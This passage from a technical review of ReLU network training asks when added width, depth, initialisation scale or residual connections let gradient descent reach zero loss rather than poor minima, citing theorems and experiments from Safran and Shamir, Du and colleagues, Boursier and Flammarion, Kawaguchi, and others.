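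| Appendix table of final states | 13.18% | 57.50% | not given |

With 10,000 runs, chance should shift each rate by no more than about one percentage point. That could account for the differences at width 17 but not those at widths 18 and 19, which the paper does not explain.

Unfinished runs are a plausible cause at width 19, because extra units can slow training. Former minima become saddles, where training can spend a long time. The loss also becomes flatter around the global minima. Safran and colleagues prove that when student and teacher have equal widths, the curvature at a global minimum is at least about 0.09 in every direction. With an extra unit, two student units can together match one teacher unit. Moving them apart by ε changes the predictions by about ε on a strip of inputs about ε wide, so the loss rises only in proportion to ε³. Gradient flow then shrinks ε roughly like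 1/t, where t is the training time, instead of exponentially.

If the comparison of methods counted only finished runs as successes, many of the missing 22.5% at width 19 might have been on their way to the global minimum. The 99.48% success rate for the version that also trains the output weights fits this explanation, as does the absence of failures in Safran and Shamir's 1,000 runs. But unfinished runs would also lower the rate at width 18, where plain gradient descent has a higher success rate than the runs sorted by reversed units, so part of the discrepancy remains unexplained.

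The failure rates in the two studies also differ more than Huang and colleagues suggest when they call them close. When both networks have width 17, the rates are similar, at 86.8% and 89.7%. With one extra unit, Huang and colleagues count 36.9% of runs as ending in a poor minimum, compared with 20.9% in the earlier study. For a teacher of 12 units, the rates are 5.7% and 0.3%. Differences in the starting weights or in the rule for classifying runs could cause such gaps. In both studies, though, failures become much rarer with each extra unit when the teacher stays the same.

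### How far do the rates carry over?

The failure rates in these experiments describe only one kind of poor minimum, because the setup excludes several other ways in which real training can fail. Gaussian inputs and units without biases rule out dead layers and copies of the linear fit. The loss covers the whole input distribution, so the student also cannot reach a low loss by fitting only a finite sample.

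Other simplifications seem to matter less. Training the output weights along with the input weights hardly changed the success rate at student width 17 and raised it by about four percentage points at 18. Stochastic gradient descent that uses a new example at every step follows the same equations as gradient flow if the learning rate is small enough. Training also got stuck with reversed units when the activation function had a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, but Huang and colleagues saw no reversed units in a few runs with a smooth, S-shaped activation function.

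If the length of each weight vector is fixed, the extra units can't shrink to zero, so they disturb the output even when the other units match the teacher perfectly. With 19 student units and 17 teacher units, the best loss Huang and colleagues found was about 0.355. A positive final loss in this setting is therefore not evidence of a poor minimum.

How the rates depend on the teacher is harder to assess. Safran and Shamir prove that their poor minima also exist for nearly all random teachers if there are enough input coordinates, because random directions are then almost at right angles. Their result does not cover how often training reaches these minima. The rates could be quite different for teachers whose units point in similar directions. The method also covers only one hidden layer, since the weighted sums in a second layer are no longer Gaussian.

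On real data, nobody knows how many units a teacher would need, so "two extra units" cannot be turned into a recommended width. Failures are also hard to recognise when the lowest possible loss is unknown. The curvature at the end of a run would be little help. *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves that in this task the Hessian's eigenvalues at several kinds of poor minima match those at the global minimum, up to a difference that shrinks like one over the square root of the input dimension.

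## What does random initialisation decide?

In the teacher-student runs of Huang and colleagues, the random starting weights alone determined whether a network of a given width reached zero loss or a poor minimum. The starting weights determine the activation region in which training begins, and their scale, or typical size, affects how far the units turn before the loss stops falling. Wide enough networks with large starting weights provably reach zero loss, but small enough starting weights can leave a network of any width at a poor point.

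### How good is the starting region?

Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, estimated how likely a random start is to lie in a region that contains good weights. They mostly study one hidden layer without biases and allow any loss that is convex in the predictions. Their regions are activation regions, split further by the sign of each output weight. Inside such a region, the prediction depends on the weights only through the products $z_k = v_k w_k$, and it is linear in them:

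$$f(x_i) = \sum_k a_{ik}\, z_k \cdot x_i.$$

The loss is therefore convex in the products, and if we restrict it to one region, every local minimum has the lowest loss in that region. Safran and Shamir call these regions basins, although training can move the weights out of them.

Adding units never raises the lowest loss in the starting region, because their weights can go to zero without changing sign. The network then stays in the region and computes what it would have computed without them.

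The chance of a good start is easiest to work out when the inputs are linearly independent. To fit an example exactly, the region needs a unit that is on for that example and whose output weight has the same sign as the target. A random unit meets both conditions with a probability of 1/4. Its input weights can then produce the right value on that example and zero on the others. With m examples and d units, the starting region therefore contains a perfect fit with a probability of at least

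$$1 - m\left(\tfrac34\right)^d.$$

For 100 examples, 33 units are enough for 99%.

Judging by the starting region can be too pessimistic about training. For a width-10 network with inputs 1 and −1, both with target 1, the starting region lacks a perfect fit in 11% of initialisations, but gradient flow from small Gaussian weights fails in only 1.8%. The rates differ because some units' output weights start with the wrong sign and change it during training.

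Linear independence requires at least as many input coordinates as examples. Safran and Shamir give two narrow results for larger data sets. One covers data that a small network can fit exactly. Suppose that network has five units, each unit's output weight times the length of its input weight vector is at most 1, and no input is longer than 1. If the inputs span two dimensions, a network with 3,142 randomly initialised units has a 92% chance of starting in a region that contains a point with a mean squared error of 0.01 or less. If they span ten dimensions, the theorem requires about 10¹⁸ units.

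The other result covers clustered inputs, with no more clusters than coordinates. A width on the order of the logarithm of the number of coordinates is enough, but the clusters have to be extremely tight. With 64 coordinates, a cluster's radius can be at most 0.06% of the distance from its centre to the origin.

For networks of any depth, Safran and Shamir prove that about half of all random starts have a higher loss than predicting zero everywhere. Flipping the signs of all output weights gives an equally likely network with the opposite predictions, and because the loss is convex, the two networks cannot both have a lower loss than predicting zero. Under mild conditions, a continuous path along which the loss always falls then connects such a high-loss start to a global minimum. They construct it by taking any path to the minimum and rescaling the output weights along it. At each point,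 scaling these weights to zero brings the loss below its starting value and scaling them up enough brings it above, so some factor gives the required loss. They stress that gradient descent need not follow this path.

The curvature of the loss at initialisation can also contain information about the solution. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025), in *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, studied this in a teacher-student task whose units square their weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU. They found that the direction of lowest curvature at random weights points partly towards the teacher's weights if the number of examples per input coordinate is above a threshold, and is unrelated to them otherwise.

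Adding student units usually lowers the threshold. For a teacher with one unit, it can fall to half an example per coordinate in the limit of many student units. At intermediate widths, however, the predicted threshold sometimes rises slightly as units are added. Annesi and colleagues did not study training itself, so they leave open how much gradient descent benefits.

### Why wide networks with large starts reach zero loss

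In 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel, which describes training in the limit of infinite width. According to Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, their theorem covers only a finite training time and does not establish convergence to a global minimum. For one hidden ReLU layer of finite width, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved such convergence. Their network is

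$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} v_k \max(0,\, w_k\cdot x).$$

Each input weight starts as a random draw from a standard Gaussian, and each output weight is 1 or −1 at random. In the basic version, training changes only the input weights.

Let K = GGᵀ be the tangent kernel. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the predictions change according to

$$\frac{d\hat Y}{dt} = K\,(Y - \hat Y).$$

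If the smallest eigenvalue of K stays at or above λ₀/2 for some λ₀ > 0, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 t}$. This eigenvalue is positive exactly when the Jacobian has full rank. The proof therefore requires the tangent features to have full rank, with some margin, at initialisation and throughout training.

At the start, the entry of K for two examples is the dot product of their inputs times the share of units that are on for both. As the width grows, this share approaches a probability. For inputs of length 1, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the limit in closed form:

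$$K^\infty_{ij} = \frac{x_i\cdot x_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(x_i\cdot x_j)\big)}{2\pi}.$$

The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is λ₀, and it is positive if no two inputs are parallel. As a function of a unit's weight vector w, the features of one example x jump where w · x = 0, because the unit switches on there. On most of this border, the features of all the other examples are continuous, so no combination of them can cancel the jump. *Convergence rates for gradient descent in the training of overparameterized artificial neural networks* (2021) uses an argument about such borders to cover other piecewise linear activations.

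In the two-input example, K is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the shares of units that are on for the inputs 1 and −1. Both shares approach 1/2 as the width grows, and K is singular only if all the units have the same sign.

Units could still switch on or off during training and make the features redundant. Du and colleagues rule this out in three steps:

- A unit can switch on a given example only if its weight vector moves at least as far as its distance from the border w · x = 0. Since the weights start as standard Gaussian numbers, only about 0.8R of the units start within a small distance R of any one border. If no unit moves further than R, most of the activation pattern is unchanged, and K is too.
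- As long as the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the error shrinks exponentially. The total distance that any unit travels is then limited, and the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.
- If the network is wide enough, this limit is smaller than the R that would damage the kernel. The eigenvalue then never reaches λ₀/2, and both statements hold for the whole run.

In the lazy regime, the network can fit the data while each unit hardly changes, because there are so many units. If each of d units changes its output by about 1/√d, and the network multiplies each output by 1/√d, the total change in the prediction is of order 1.

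The starting weights have to be large. If they were 100 times smaller, every unit would be 100 times closer to its borders, and movements of the same length would switch many more units. The projected loss J would be the same.

To test the theory, Du and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 random points on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with noise as targets. Wider networks learned faster, a smaller share of their activation pattern changed, and their weights moved less from their starting values. This data set is an easy case, since linear regression on the 1,000 coordinates can fit 1,000 random points exactly.

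### How wide is wide enough for the proofs?

The theorem of Du and colleagues requires a width on the order of

$$\frac{m^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3},$$

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Similar inputs make this much worse. For two inputs at right angles, λ₀ is 0.5, but for two with a correlation of 0.99 it is 0.027, which multiplies the required width by about 110,000.

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) proves that randomly initialised ReLU layers do not amplify or shrink a signal exponentially with depth. Near the random start, the loss is almost convex, so gradient descent does not get trapped there. The required width is polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between two examples.

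Du, Lee and colleagues give that polynomial as $m^{30}H^{30}$. Their own theorem is for smooth activations such as softplus, and the width it requires grows exponentially with depth unless the network has residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

Later work lowered the exponents. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020) require more than m² parameters, and Cao and Gu (2019) assume a width of m⁷ for stochastic gradient descent. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the data. Its last column is for 1,000 examples, ten input coordinates and, in the deep cases, three hidden layers.

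| Network | Required width | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden ReLU layer, Du and colleagues | m⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| One hidden layer, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | m²/dₓ | 10⁵ |
| Deep ReLU, Allen-Zhu and colleagues | m³⁰H³⁰ | 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Deep ReLU, Cao and Gu | m⁷ | 10²¹ |
| Deep with smooth units, Du, Lee and colleagues | m⁴ times an exponential in H | above 10¹² |
| The same with residual connections | m⁴H² | 9 × 10¹² |

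For the same data and one hidden layer, counting features suggests a width of 100. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are large, and attribute this to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU kinks. For classification with the logistic loss and one hidden layer, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) need a width that grows only as a power of log m, but their argument relies on a property that deep networks lack. For deep ReLU networks, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still assumes a width polynomial in the depth, the number of examples and the input dimension.

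These proofs show one way that width helps, but it probably isn't how width helps in ordinary networks. The MNIST networks that reached perfect accuracy with 32 units per layer were far narrower than the proofs require, and J fell during training, which does not fit fully lazy training.

### With a small start, units turn before they grow

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, studied the opposite case. The weights in their network start at a size of about s/√d, where d is the number of units and s is a small number that does not depend on d. Each unit then adds about s²/d to a prediction. With 10,000 units and s = 0.001, each unit adds about 10⁻¹⁰, compared with about 0.01 in the network of Du and colleagues.

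While all the weights are this small, the predictions are close to zero and the errors are nearly equal to the targets. Under gradient flow on the average squared loss, a unit with input weights w and output weight v follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = v\,D, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = w\cdot D, \qquad D = \frac1m\sum_{i\,:\,\text{unit on}} y_i x_i.$$

The vector D is an average of the inputs that switch the unit on, weighted by their targets. It doesn't depend on the other units, because they have not yet affected the errors.

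A unit with a positive output weight turns towards its D. If v equals the length of w, the angle θ between w and D shrinks at the rate ‖D‖ sin θ, while the unit's size grows at the relative rate ‖D‖ cos θ. Once the unit is nearly aligned, its size grows like $e^{\|D\|t}$ and its angle shrinks by the same factor. With s = 0.001, a unit has to grow about a thousandfold before it affects the predictions. Its angle to D shrinks about a thousandfold in that time, so it is nearly aligned with D well before then.

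The units end up pointing in a few directions, where w and D line up. Each activation region contains at most one such direction, and most contain none. According to Boursier and Flammarion, the studies that follow training from start to finish on particular data sets find one or two directions, except for one that finds four. Their first theorem describes precisely how the units turn toward these directions, under technical conditions. One condition is that each output weight starts at least as large, in absolute value, as the length of the unit's input weights, which fixes the output weight's sign for the whole run. The theorem applies when s is below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width.

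### A data set on which width doesn't help

Boursier and Flammarion use this effect to build a task on which gradient flow fails at any width. The task has three data points whose first coordinates are near −1, 0 and 1 and whose targets are near 1, 0 and 1. A second coordinate near 1 acts as a bias. For example, first coordinates of −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1 meet their conditions. Two units can fit these points exactly, one for each arm of the V the points form.

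A unit with a positive output weight that is initially on only for the left-hand input has D = (−0.3, 0.33). This has a positive dot product with the middle input (0, 1), so the unit turns until it is on for that input too. D then becomes (−0.3, 0.37), which has a positive dot product with the right-hand input (0.9, 1). Every such unit therefore ends up on for all three inputs and points along the common direction D = (0, 0.7). Units that are initially off for all three inputs never move.

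The active positive units now behave like one unit that is active at every data point, so they can only fit a straight line as they grow. The best line is the constant 0.7, which gives errors of 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3, and a loss of 0.27.

At that point, a positive unit that was on for only one of the outer inputs would reduce the loss, but no such unit is left. A negative unit could reduce the loss only by lowering the prediction at the middle input, but any unit that is on there is also on for at least one outer input, where the prediction is already too low. For these data, the harm at the outer inputs always outweighs the benefit at the middle one, so the negative units don't grow.

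Their Theorem 2 covers the whole family of data sets. If s is below a threshold that depends only on the data, gradient flow converges to weights that reproduce the least-squares line on the three inputs, at any width and in the limit of infinite width. The end point is a true local minimum if every output weight starts strictly larger than the length of its unit's input weights. If the two start equal, some units may shrink to zero, and the end point is then a saddle, where a small change to the weights could reduce the loss.

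Boursier and Flammarion trained 200,000 units with s = 0.001 on the inputs −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125, with targets 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8. After two million steps of gradient descent, the network had settled on the least-squares line, which has a loss of about 0.26. A random start of this width almost certainly lies in a region that contains a perfect fit, which is the kind of good starting region that Safran and Shamir's theorems are about. Starting there did not help, because the early turning took the units out of that region.

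A network in the lazy regime would fit all three points, because no two inputs are parallel once they include the bias coordinate. On this task, the initialisation scale determines whether training reaches zero loss or a poor one, and adding width at a small scale doesn't change the result.

Chizat and Bach (2018) and Wojtowytsch (2020) proved that infinitely wide networks reach a global minimum in a similar regime, but their proofs require the units to keep covering every direction, so that some unit can always grow and reduce the loss. This holds for differentiable activations, or for ReLUs with infinite data. With ReLUs and a finite data set, units that turn early in training can leave whole ranges of directions empty.

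How common such failures are is an open question. The three-point data sets form a set of positive volume, but some changes to the set-up remove the failure:

- If some output weights start smaller than the length of their unit's input weights, they can change sign early in training. All directions remain covered, and training on these data reaches a global minimum.
- With leaky ReLUs, no unit is ever fully off, and some units turn so slowly that they still cover other directions later. The failure theorem then holds only if s may shrink as the width grows.

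However, in a second experiment, without the condition on the output weights, the network failed to fit the data. Boursier and Flammarion took 40 points on a line, with targets from a teacher of eight units, and trained a very wide network from independent Gaussian weights. The trained network was equivalent to one with five units and missed two small bumps in the teacher's function, because no units were left in the narrow ranges of directions needed to fit them. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that for structured data in few dimensions, the number of directions that survive early turning does not grow with the number of examples. If so, a network with small initial weights could not fit large data sets of this kind at any width.

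With weight decay, a small initialisation can cause a milder failure. Boursier and colleagues constructed data sets with as many examples as coordinates, on which all the units again align and act as a single unit. One unit can fit these data almost perfectly, but the penalised loss is not minimal, because a network that uses two directions could fit them with smaller weights. The result holds for any width of at least two, with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^d.

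They also trained networks of 100 units on five-dimensional data from this family. When the initial weights were small, the hidden weights concentrated in a few directions within 1,000 passes through the data. When the initial weights were large, the network had fitted the data after about 1,000 passes, but the hidden weights spanned all five dimensions until around ten million passes.

### Networks that start dead

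Some random starts leave a network with no gradient at all on an input, at any initial scale. In a network without biases, a unit's weighted sum on a given input is equally likely to be positive or negative, as long as the layer below is not entirely off. A layer of d units is therefore entirely off with a probability of $2^{-d}$, and every later layer then receives only zeros. With H hidden layers, the chance that the output is zero on that input is

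$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-d}\right)^H.$$

| Width | 1 hidden layer | 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

When the risk is small, adding one unit to every layer roughly halves it, while adding a layer increases it. Keeping the risk below 1% requires a width of at least 10 for a network with ten layers and at least 14 for one with a hundred.

Being dead on one input is less serious than being dead on the whole training set, because the other examples still produce gradients that can switch units back on. Without biases, the first layer cannot be off for both x and −x, so a varied data set helps protect it from being dead on every example.

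Later layers have less protection, because random ReLU layers bring different inputs closer together. In a wide layer, two inputs at an angle θ come out at an angle θ′ given by

$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

Two opposite inputs are 90° apart after one layer and about 31° apart after ten, so a deep layer that is off for one input is more likely to be off for the others too.

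With random biases, units in a layer can be on even when the previous layer is off, so the output is zero only if the last hidden layer is off. This has probability $2^{-d}$ at any depth. The same term appears in Safran and Shamir's result on falling paths, where the chance of starting above the loss of the zero prediction is at least ½(1 − $2^{-d}$). If the biases start at zero instead, any hidden layer that is off makes the output zero. Even with random biases, the network gives the same output for all inputs for which an earlier layer is off.

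Initialisation can also place units too far from their kinks. Suppose that all inputs have length at most 1, the input weights are standard Gaussian, and every bias starts at 10. Each unit is then on for every example, as in the copied linear fit. In the lazy regime, no unit moves far enough to switch off, so training ends at the loss of linear regression. Extra width makes this outcome harder to escape, because each unit moves less. If every bias starts at −10 instead, all units are off and training never begins.

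In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2020), Goldblum and colleagues trained image networks from unusual starting weights, and the networks ended at high losses. Boursier and colleagues cite that paper among the evidence that poor minima are common in ReLU networks.

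## Does adding depth help in the same way as adding width?

Adding depth helps only partly in the same way as adding width. An extra layer, like an extra unit, adds parameters and tangent features, and it never raises the lowest loss a network can reach. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a new hidden layer can copy the layer below it. But the weights of successive layers multiply one another, which creates obstacles to training that extra width does not. In several experiments on images, deeper networks ended at a higher training loss than shallower ones.

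### Depth without ReLUs

Removing the ReLUs isolates the effect of depth. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so it computes Rx, where

$$R = W_{H+1} W_H \cdots W_1.$$

Adding depth to a linear network does not expand the set of functions it can compute, but it makes the loss non-convex in the weights. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum of the squared loss is still global, at any depth and for any layer widths, which settled a conjecture Baldi and Hornik published in 1989. The theorem places mild conditions on the data, which Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, reduced to requiring that the input and target matrices each have full row rank.

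Lu and Kawaguchi compare the network with a linear regression whose coefficient matrix R can be any matrix with rank at most the width of the narrowest layer. Suppose the weights form a local minimum. If one weight matrix lacks full rank, a tiny change can give it full rank without changing the loss, because the loss is an ordinary least-squares problem in that matrix when the others stay fixed. The new weights are still a local minimum. Repeating this step gives the product of the weight matrices, R, the highest rank the network allows. Small changes to the weight matrices can then produce every allowed matrix close to R, so R is also a local minimum of the regression. They then show that the regression has no poor local minima.

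*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result to any convex, differentiable loss, provided that the hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input or all at least as wide as the output. The loss must be differentiable because deep linear networks can have poor local minima when a convex loss has kinks.

Depth does change the saddles. With one hidden layer, the loss curves downward in some direction at every saddle. From two hidden layers on, Kawaguchi proves that there are saddles with no downward curvature at all. Take a network with one unit per layer and a single training input, 1, with target 1. If every weight has the same value s, gradient flow on the loss gives

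$$\frac{ds}{dt} = s^{H}\left(1 - s^{H+1}\right).$$

The point s = 0 is a saddle at every depth, but training leaves it more slowly with each extra layer. The table shows how long s takes to grow from 0.01 to 0.9.

| Hidden layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 5 | 100 | 5,000 | 330,000 |

None of these networks has a poor local minimum, but the deeper ones would still have a high loss at the end of a training run of fixed length. Starting at s = 1 avoids this delay, so the delay depends on the initial scale as much as on depth.

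### What ReLU breaks

In a ReLU network, different examples switch on different units, so each example i has its own product,

$$R_i = W_{H+1} A_i^{(H)} W_H \cdots A_i^{(1)} W_1,$$

where the diagonal matrix $A_i^{(l)}$ has a 1 for each unit in layer l that is on for example i and a 0 for each that is off. All these products share the same weights, so the problem no longer reduces to one regression. In the example with inputs 1 and −1, both with target 1, the product for −1 is zero at the poor minimum, and no small change of the weights makes it nonzero.

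The linear network has a good landscape, but its lowest loss is high. On the same two inputs, without biases, that loss is 1, because any slope that improves the fit on one input worsens it equally on the other. The ReLU network's loss is only 1/2 even at its poor minimum.

Kawaguchi also states a version of the result for ReLU networks, under a strong assumption taken from the spin-glass work of Choromanska and colleagues. Every path through the network is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs and the weights, and the loss uses the network's average output. Averaging makes the network linear again, so its lowest possible loss on the two inputs above is 1, although a real ReLU network can reach 0. Because the result describes this averaged model, it gives no reason to expect that real ReLU networks lack poor minima.

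### Units that act linearly on the training data

A ReLU unit that is on for every training example behaves like a linear unit on those data. Kawaguchi and colleagues use this in their Theorem 2 to recover part of the linear result for real ReLU networks. Choose a starting layer t, where t = 0 means the raw inputs. The theorem requires two things of the weights:

- Every hidden layer above t contains at least as many linearly acting units as the network has outputs.
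- The linearly acting units in one hidden layer send nothing to the other units of the next hidden layer. They may receive input from any unit.

With one output, a chain of single units, one in each layer above t, is enough. Let $\Phi$ contain the outputs of any chosen layers from t up to the last hidden layer, side by side. Then every differentiable local minimum satisfies

$$L \;\le\; \min_{R}\, \tfrac12\|\Phi R - Y\|^2 .$$

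The loss is no higher than that of the best linear fit of the targets on those layers' outputs. The full theorem also subtracts from this bound a nonnegative term that tends to grow with width and depth, like the per-layer terms of Theorem 1.

The proof uses the chain as a separate path to the output. At a local minimum, the errors can't correlate with any unit's output in layer l, because a small change in that unit's weight into the chain would then reduce the loss. This argument fails if the weights further up the chain multiply to zero. In that case, the weights below can change slightly without affecting any prediction, so the nearby points reached this way must also be local minima. Applying the zero-gradient condition at all of them again shows that the errors are uncorrelated with the unit outputs in layer l.

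The guarantee can be tight. For the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with targets 0, 0 and 1, the minimum that copies the linear fit meets the conditions, and its loss equals that of linear regression, 1/12. The dead minima with a loss of 1/3 do not meet the conditions, because a unit that is off for every example does not act linearly.

Kawaguchi and colleagues write that the structure their conditions require "might naturally arise during training", but they do not measure how often it does. With one hidden layer, one output and t = 0, a single unit that is on for all the data is enough to satisfy the conditions. In the three-point example, a random unit with a bias has about a 32% chance of being on for all three points, so at least one of ten units is on for all three in 98% of random starts. For a large sample of Gaussian inputs and no biases, the chance is practically zero.

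In deeper networks, the second requirement is the harder one to meet. If a single chain runs from t = 0 through a network with three hidden layers of 100 units and one output, the chain's units must have 198 outgoing weights of exactly zero. Ordinary gradient training would not normally produce these zeros, but Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that an architecture or a training method can impose them.

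The requirement disappears if t is the second-to-last hidden layer. The last hidden layer then needs only a few units that act linearly (ten for ten classes), and one pass over the training data would be enough to count them. But the guarantee is weaker, because it compares the loss only with that of a linear fit on the last two hidden layers. That fit can be poor if training has left those layers with poor features.

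### Residual networks and the linear benchmark

Residual networks build a linear path into the architecture, because a residual block computes x + g(x) where a plain layer would compute g(x). Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, studied networks of the form

$$f(x) = w\cdot\big(x + V z(x)\big),$$

where z(x) is the output of a network of any depth. For any loss that is convex and twice differentiable in the prediction, and under mild smoothness conditions, no local minimum has a higher loss than the best linear predictor.

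Kawaguchi and Bengio (2018), in *Depth with nonlinearity creates no bad local minima in ResNets*, extended this to several outputs and showed that the loss at every local minimum equals the lowest loss of a linear model that uses both the inputs x and the features z(x), with z fixed as it is at that minimum. The argument is short for one output. The prediction is w·x + u·z(x) with u = Vᵀw, and the loss is convex in the pair (w, u). If w is not zero, small changes of w and V can move this pair in any direction, so a local minimum must be the best pair. If w is zero, V can change without affecting the predictions, and the gradient with respect to w must stay zero for every nearby V. This forces the errors to be uncorrelated with both x and z(x), which again makes the pair optimal.

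The result needs no derivatives with respect to the weights inside z, so unlike Theorem 1 it covers minima where those units are at their kinks. But it requires V to be a free matrix, which excludes convolutions.

None of this implies a good fit, for two reasons. First, the benchmark is weak. On the three points in a V shape that Boursier and Flammarion used, the best line has a loss of 0.27, so a residual network could satisfy the guarantee with that loss even though a perfect fit exists. Second, the features z(x) may not improve on the benchmark. If all units inside z are on for every example, z(x) is linear in x, and the local minimum has exactly the loss of linear regression.

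Training may also fail to reach a local minimum. Shamir gives a one-dimensional example with the loss ½(w(1 + εv) − 1)², which is zero for the linear predictor with w = 1 and v = 0. At w = 0 and v = −1/ε, the gradient is zero, the loss is 1/2 and the strongest downward curvature is only ε, so the point is a saddle that is nearly flat when ε is small. Shamir's bound on the loss near such points gets worse as the weights grow, and the theorem doesn't limit their size.

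A penalty on large weights would keep them small, but it can create new poor minima. With ε = 1, the function

$$\big(w(1+v) - 1\big)^2 + \tfrac14\,(w^2 + v^2)$$

has a local minimum near w = −1 and v = −1.6, where its value is about 1.05. The linear solution w = 0.8, v = 0 reaches 0.2. Shamir could prove a result about training only for a different architecture, in which the inputs connect straight to the output, as in w·x + v·z(x). There, stochastic gradient descent on weights confined to a bounded region comes close to the best linear predictor in that region or beats it.

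#### More than one block

Shamir's theorem treats everything inside z as a single block, but practical residual networks chain many blocks, each reading the previous block's output. *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2019) proves that a critical point of such a chain either matches the best linear predictor or has a direction of downward curvature, under two further conditions. The final representation must span all directions, and the input directions that the later blocks read must not together span the whole space. If each block reads 8 directions of a 64-dimensional representation, the second condition holds automatically for up to seven blocks after the first and can fail from the eighth on. Adding blocks therefore makes this guarantee harder to obtain.

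A network can also reach a global minimum when one of its blocks makes the representation worse for a linear fit. Yun and colleagues give an example with two blocks that perfectly fits the inputs 1, 2.5 and 3 to the targets 1, 3 and 2. A linear fit has a mean squared error of 0.32 on the raw inputs, 0.38 on the first block's output and 0 on the second block's output.

Another of their examples shows that the benefit can be modest. On six points that lie near a line, every local minimum of a plain network with one ReLU unit is at least as bad as the best line, which has an error of 0.533 for one choice of the data. A residual network with one unit has a local minimum with an error of at most 0.518. Part of this advantage comes from the function class, since the residual network can combine a line with a bend, which the plain network cannot do.

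### Deeper plain networks can train worse

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced residual networks, reported the best-known evidence against depth. On CIFAR-10, a plain 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one. On ImageNet, a plain 34-layer network had a higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training. Overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted network has a low training error. The 34-layer network can also represent every function the 18-layer one can, so the lowest training error it can reach is no higher. The whole difference must come from poor end points or unfinished training.

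The paper conjectures that the cause is slow training, since deep plain networks "may have exponentially low convergence rates". The networks already used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signal using the statistics of the current batch, so vanishing signals were an unlikely cause. Tripling the number of training steps did not remove the problem. This makes it less plausible that the networks needed only a little more training, but the cause could still be either a poor minimum or training that is a thousand times too slow.

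With skip connections, the order reversed, and the 34-layer residual network had considerably lower training error than the 18-layer one. Its validation error was 2.8 percentage points lower.

*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) measured the effect on simplified versions of both architectures:

| Network | Training loss, 32 layers | Training loss, 44 layers | Ratio |
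|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.13 | 0.46 | 3.54 |
| Residual | 0.055 | 0.083 | 1.51 |

The 44-layer plain network needed a learning rate ten times smaller than the others but trained for the same number of epochs, so some of its extra loss probably comes from unfinished training.

Skip connections mostly move the problem to greater depths. In *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020), the original residual network on CIFAR ended with a higher training loss at 1,001 layers than at 164. A modified design kept improving as depth increased to 3,002 layers, with the same 164-epoch schedule.

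Depth can also directly reduce the rank of the Jacobian. Chen and Moore (2025), in *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, study networks whose input and hidden layers all have more dimensions than there are training examples. Linear regression already fits generic data in this setting, so depth is unnecessary and any harm it does is easy to see. They construct weights with zero loss at every depth, but each extra layer adds ways for the Jacobian to lose rank. If any one ReLU layer is inactive on all the data, the part of the Jacobian for the weights has rank zero. If all weights and biases are zero, only the output bias contributes, so the rank is one, even for an activation that is never flat.

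Chen and Moore also give conditions under which depth does no such harm. If the activation has a nonzero slope everywhere, the inputs are linearly independent, and every weight matrix after the first has full rank, then the Jacobian has full rank at any depth. A smoothed ReLU can meet the slope condition, but the ReLU itself cannot. Even then, the gradient can contain a product of one slope per layer. If an off unit has a slope of 0.1, a path through ten off units contributes a factor of 10⁻¹⁰, so gradient descent hardly moves along some directions despite the full-rank Jacobian. Chen and Moore prove that these obstacles exist but do not measure how often they occur in training.

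### How narrow can a deep network be?

Width limits what depth can achieve. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) collects the known bounds. To approximate every continuous function on a bounded region, a ReLU network with $d_x$ inputs and $d_y$ outputs needs a width of at least $d_x + 1$, however deep it is, and a width of $d_x + d_y$ is always enough with sufficient depth. For 64-pixel images and ten classes, the minimum width is between 65 and 74.

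Fitting a finite training set requires much less width. If the inputs are all different and the network has one output, some direction gives each input a different projection, and the first layer can compute that projection. The remaining layers then only need to fit a function of one variable, for which a width of 2 is enough. So a network of width 2 with biases and enough layers can bring the training loss as close to zero as desired.

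Training may not find those weights. The formula for dead networks in the previous section gives a 94% probability that a random network with a width of 2, ten hidden layers and biases that start at zero outputs zero on any given input.

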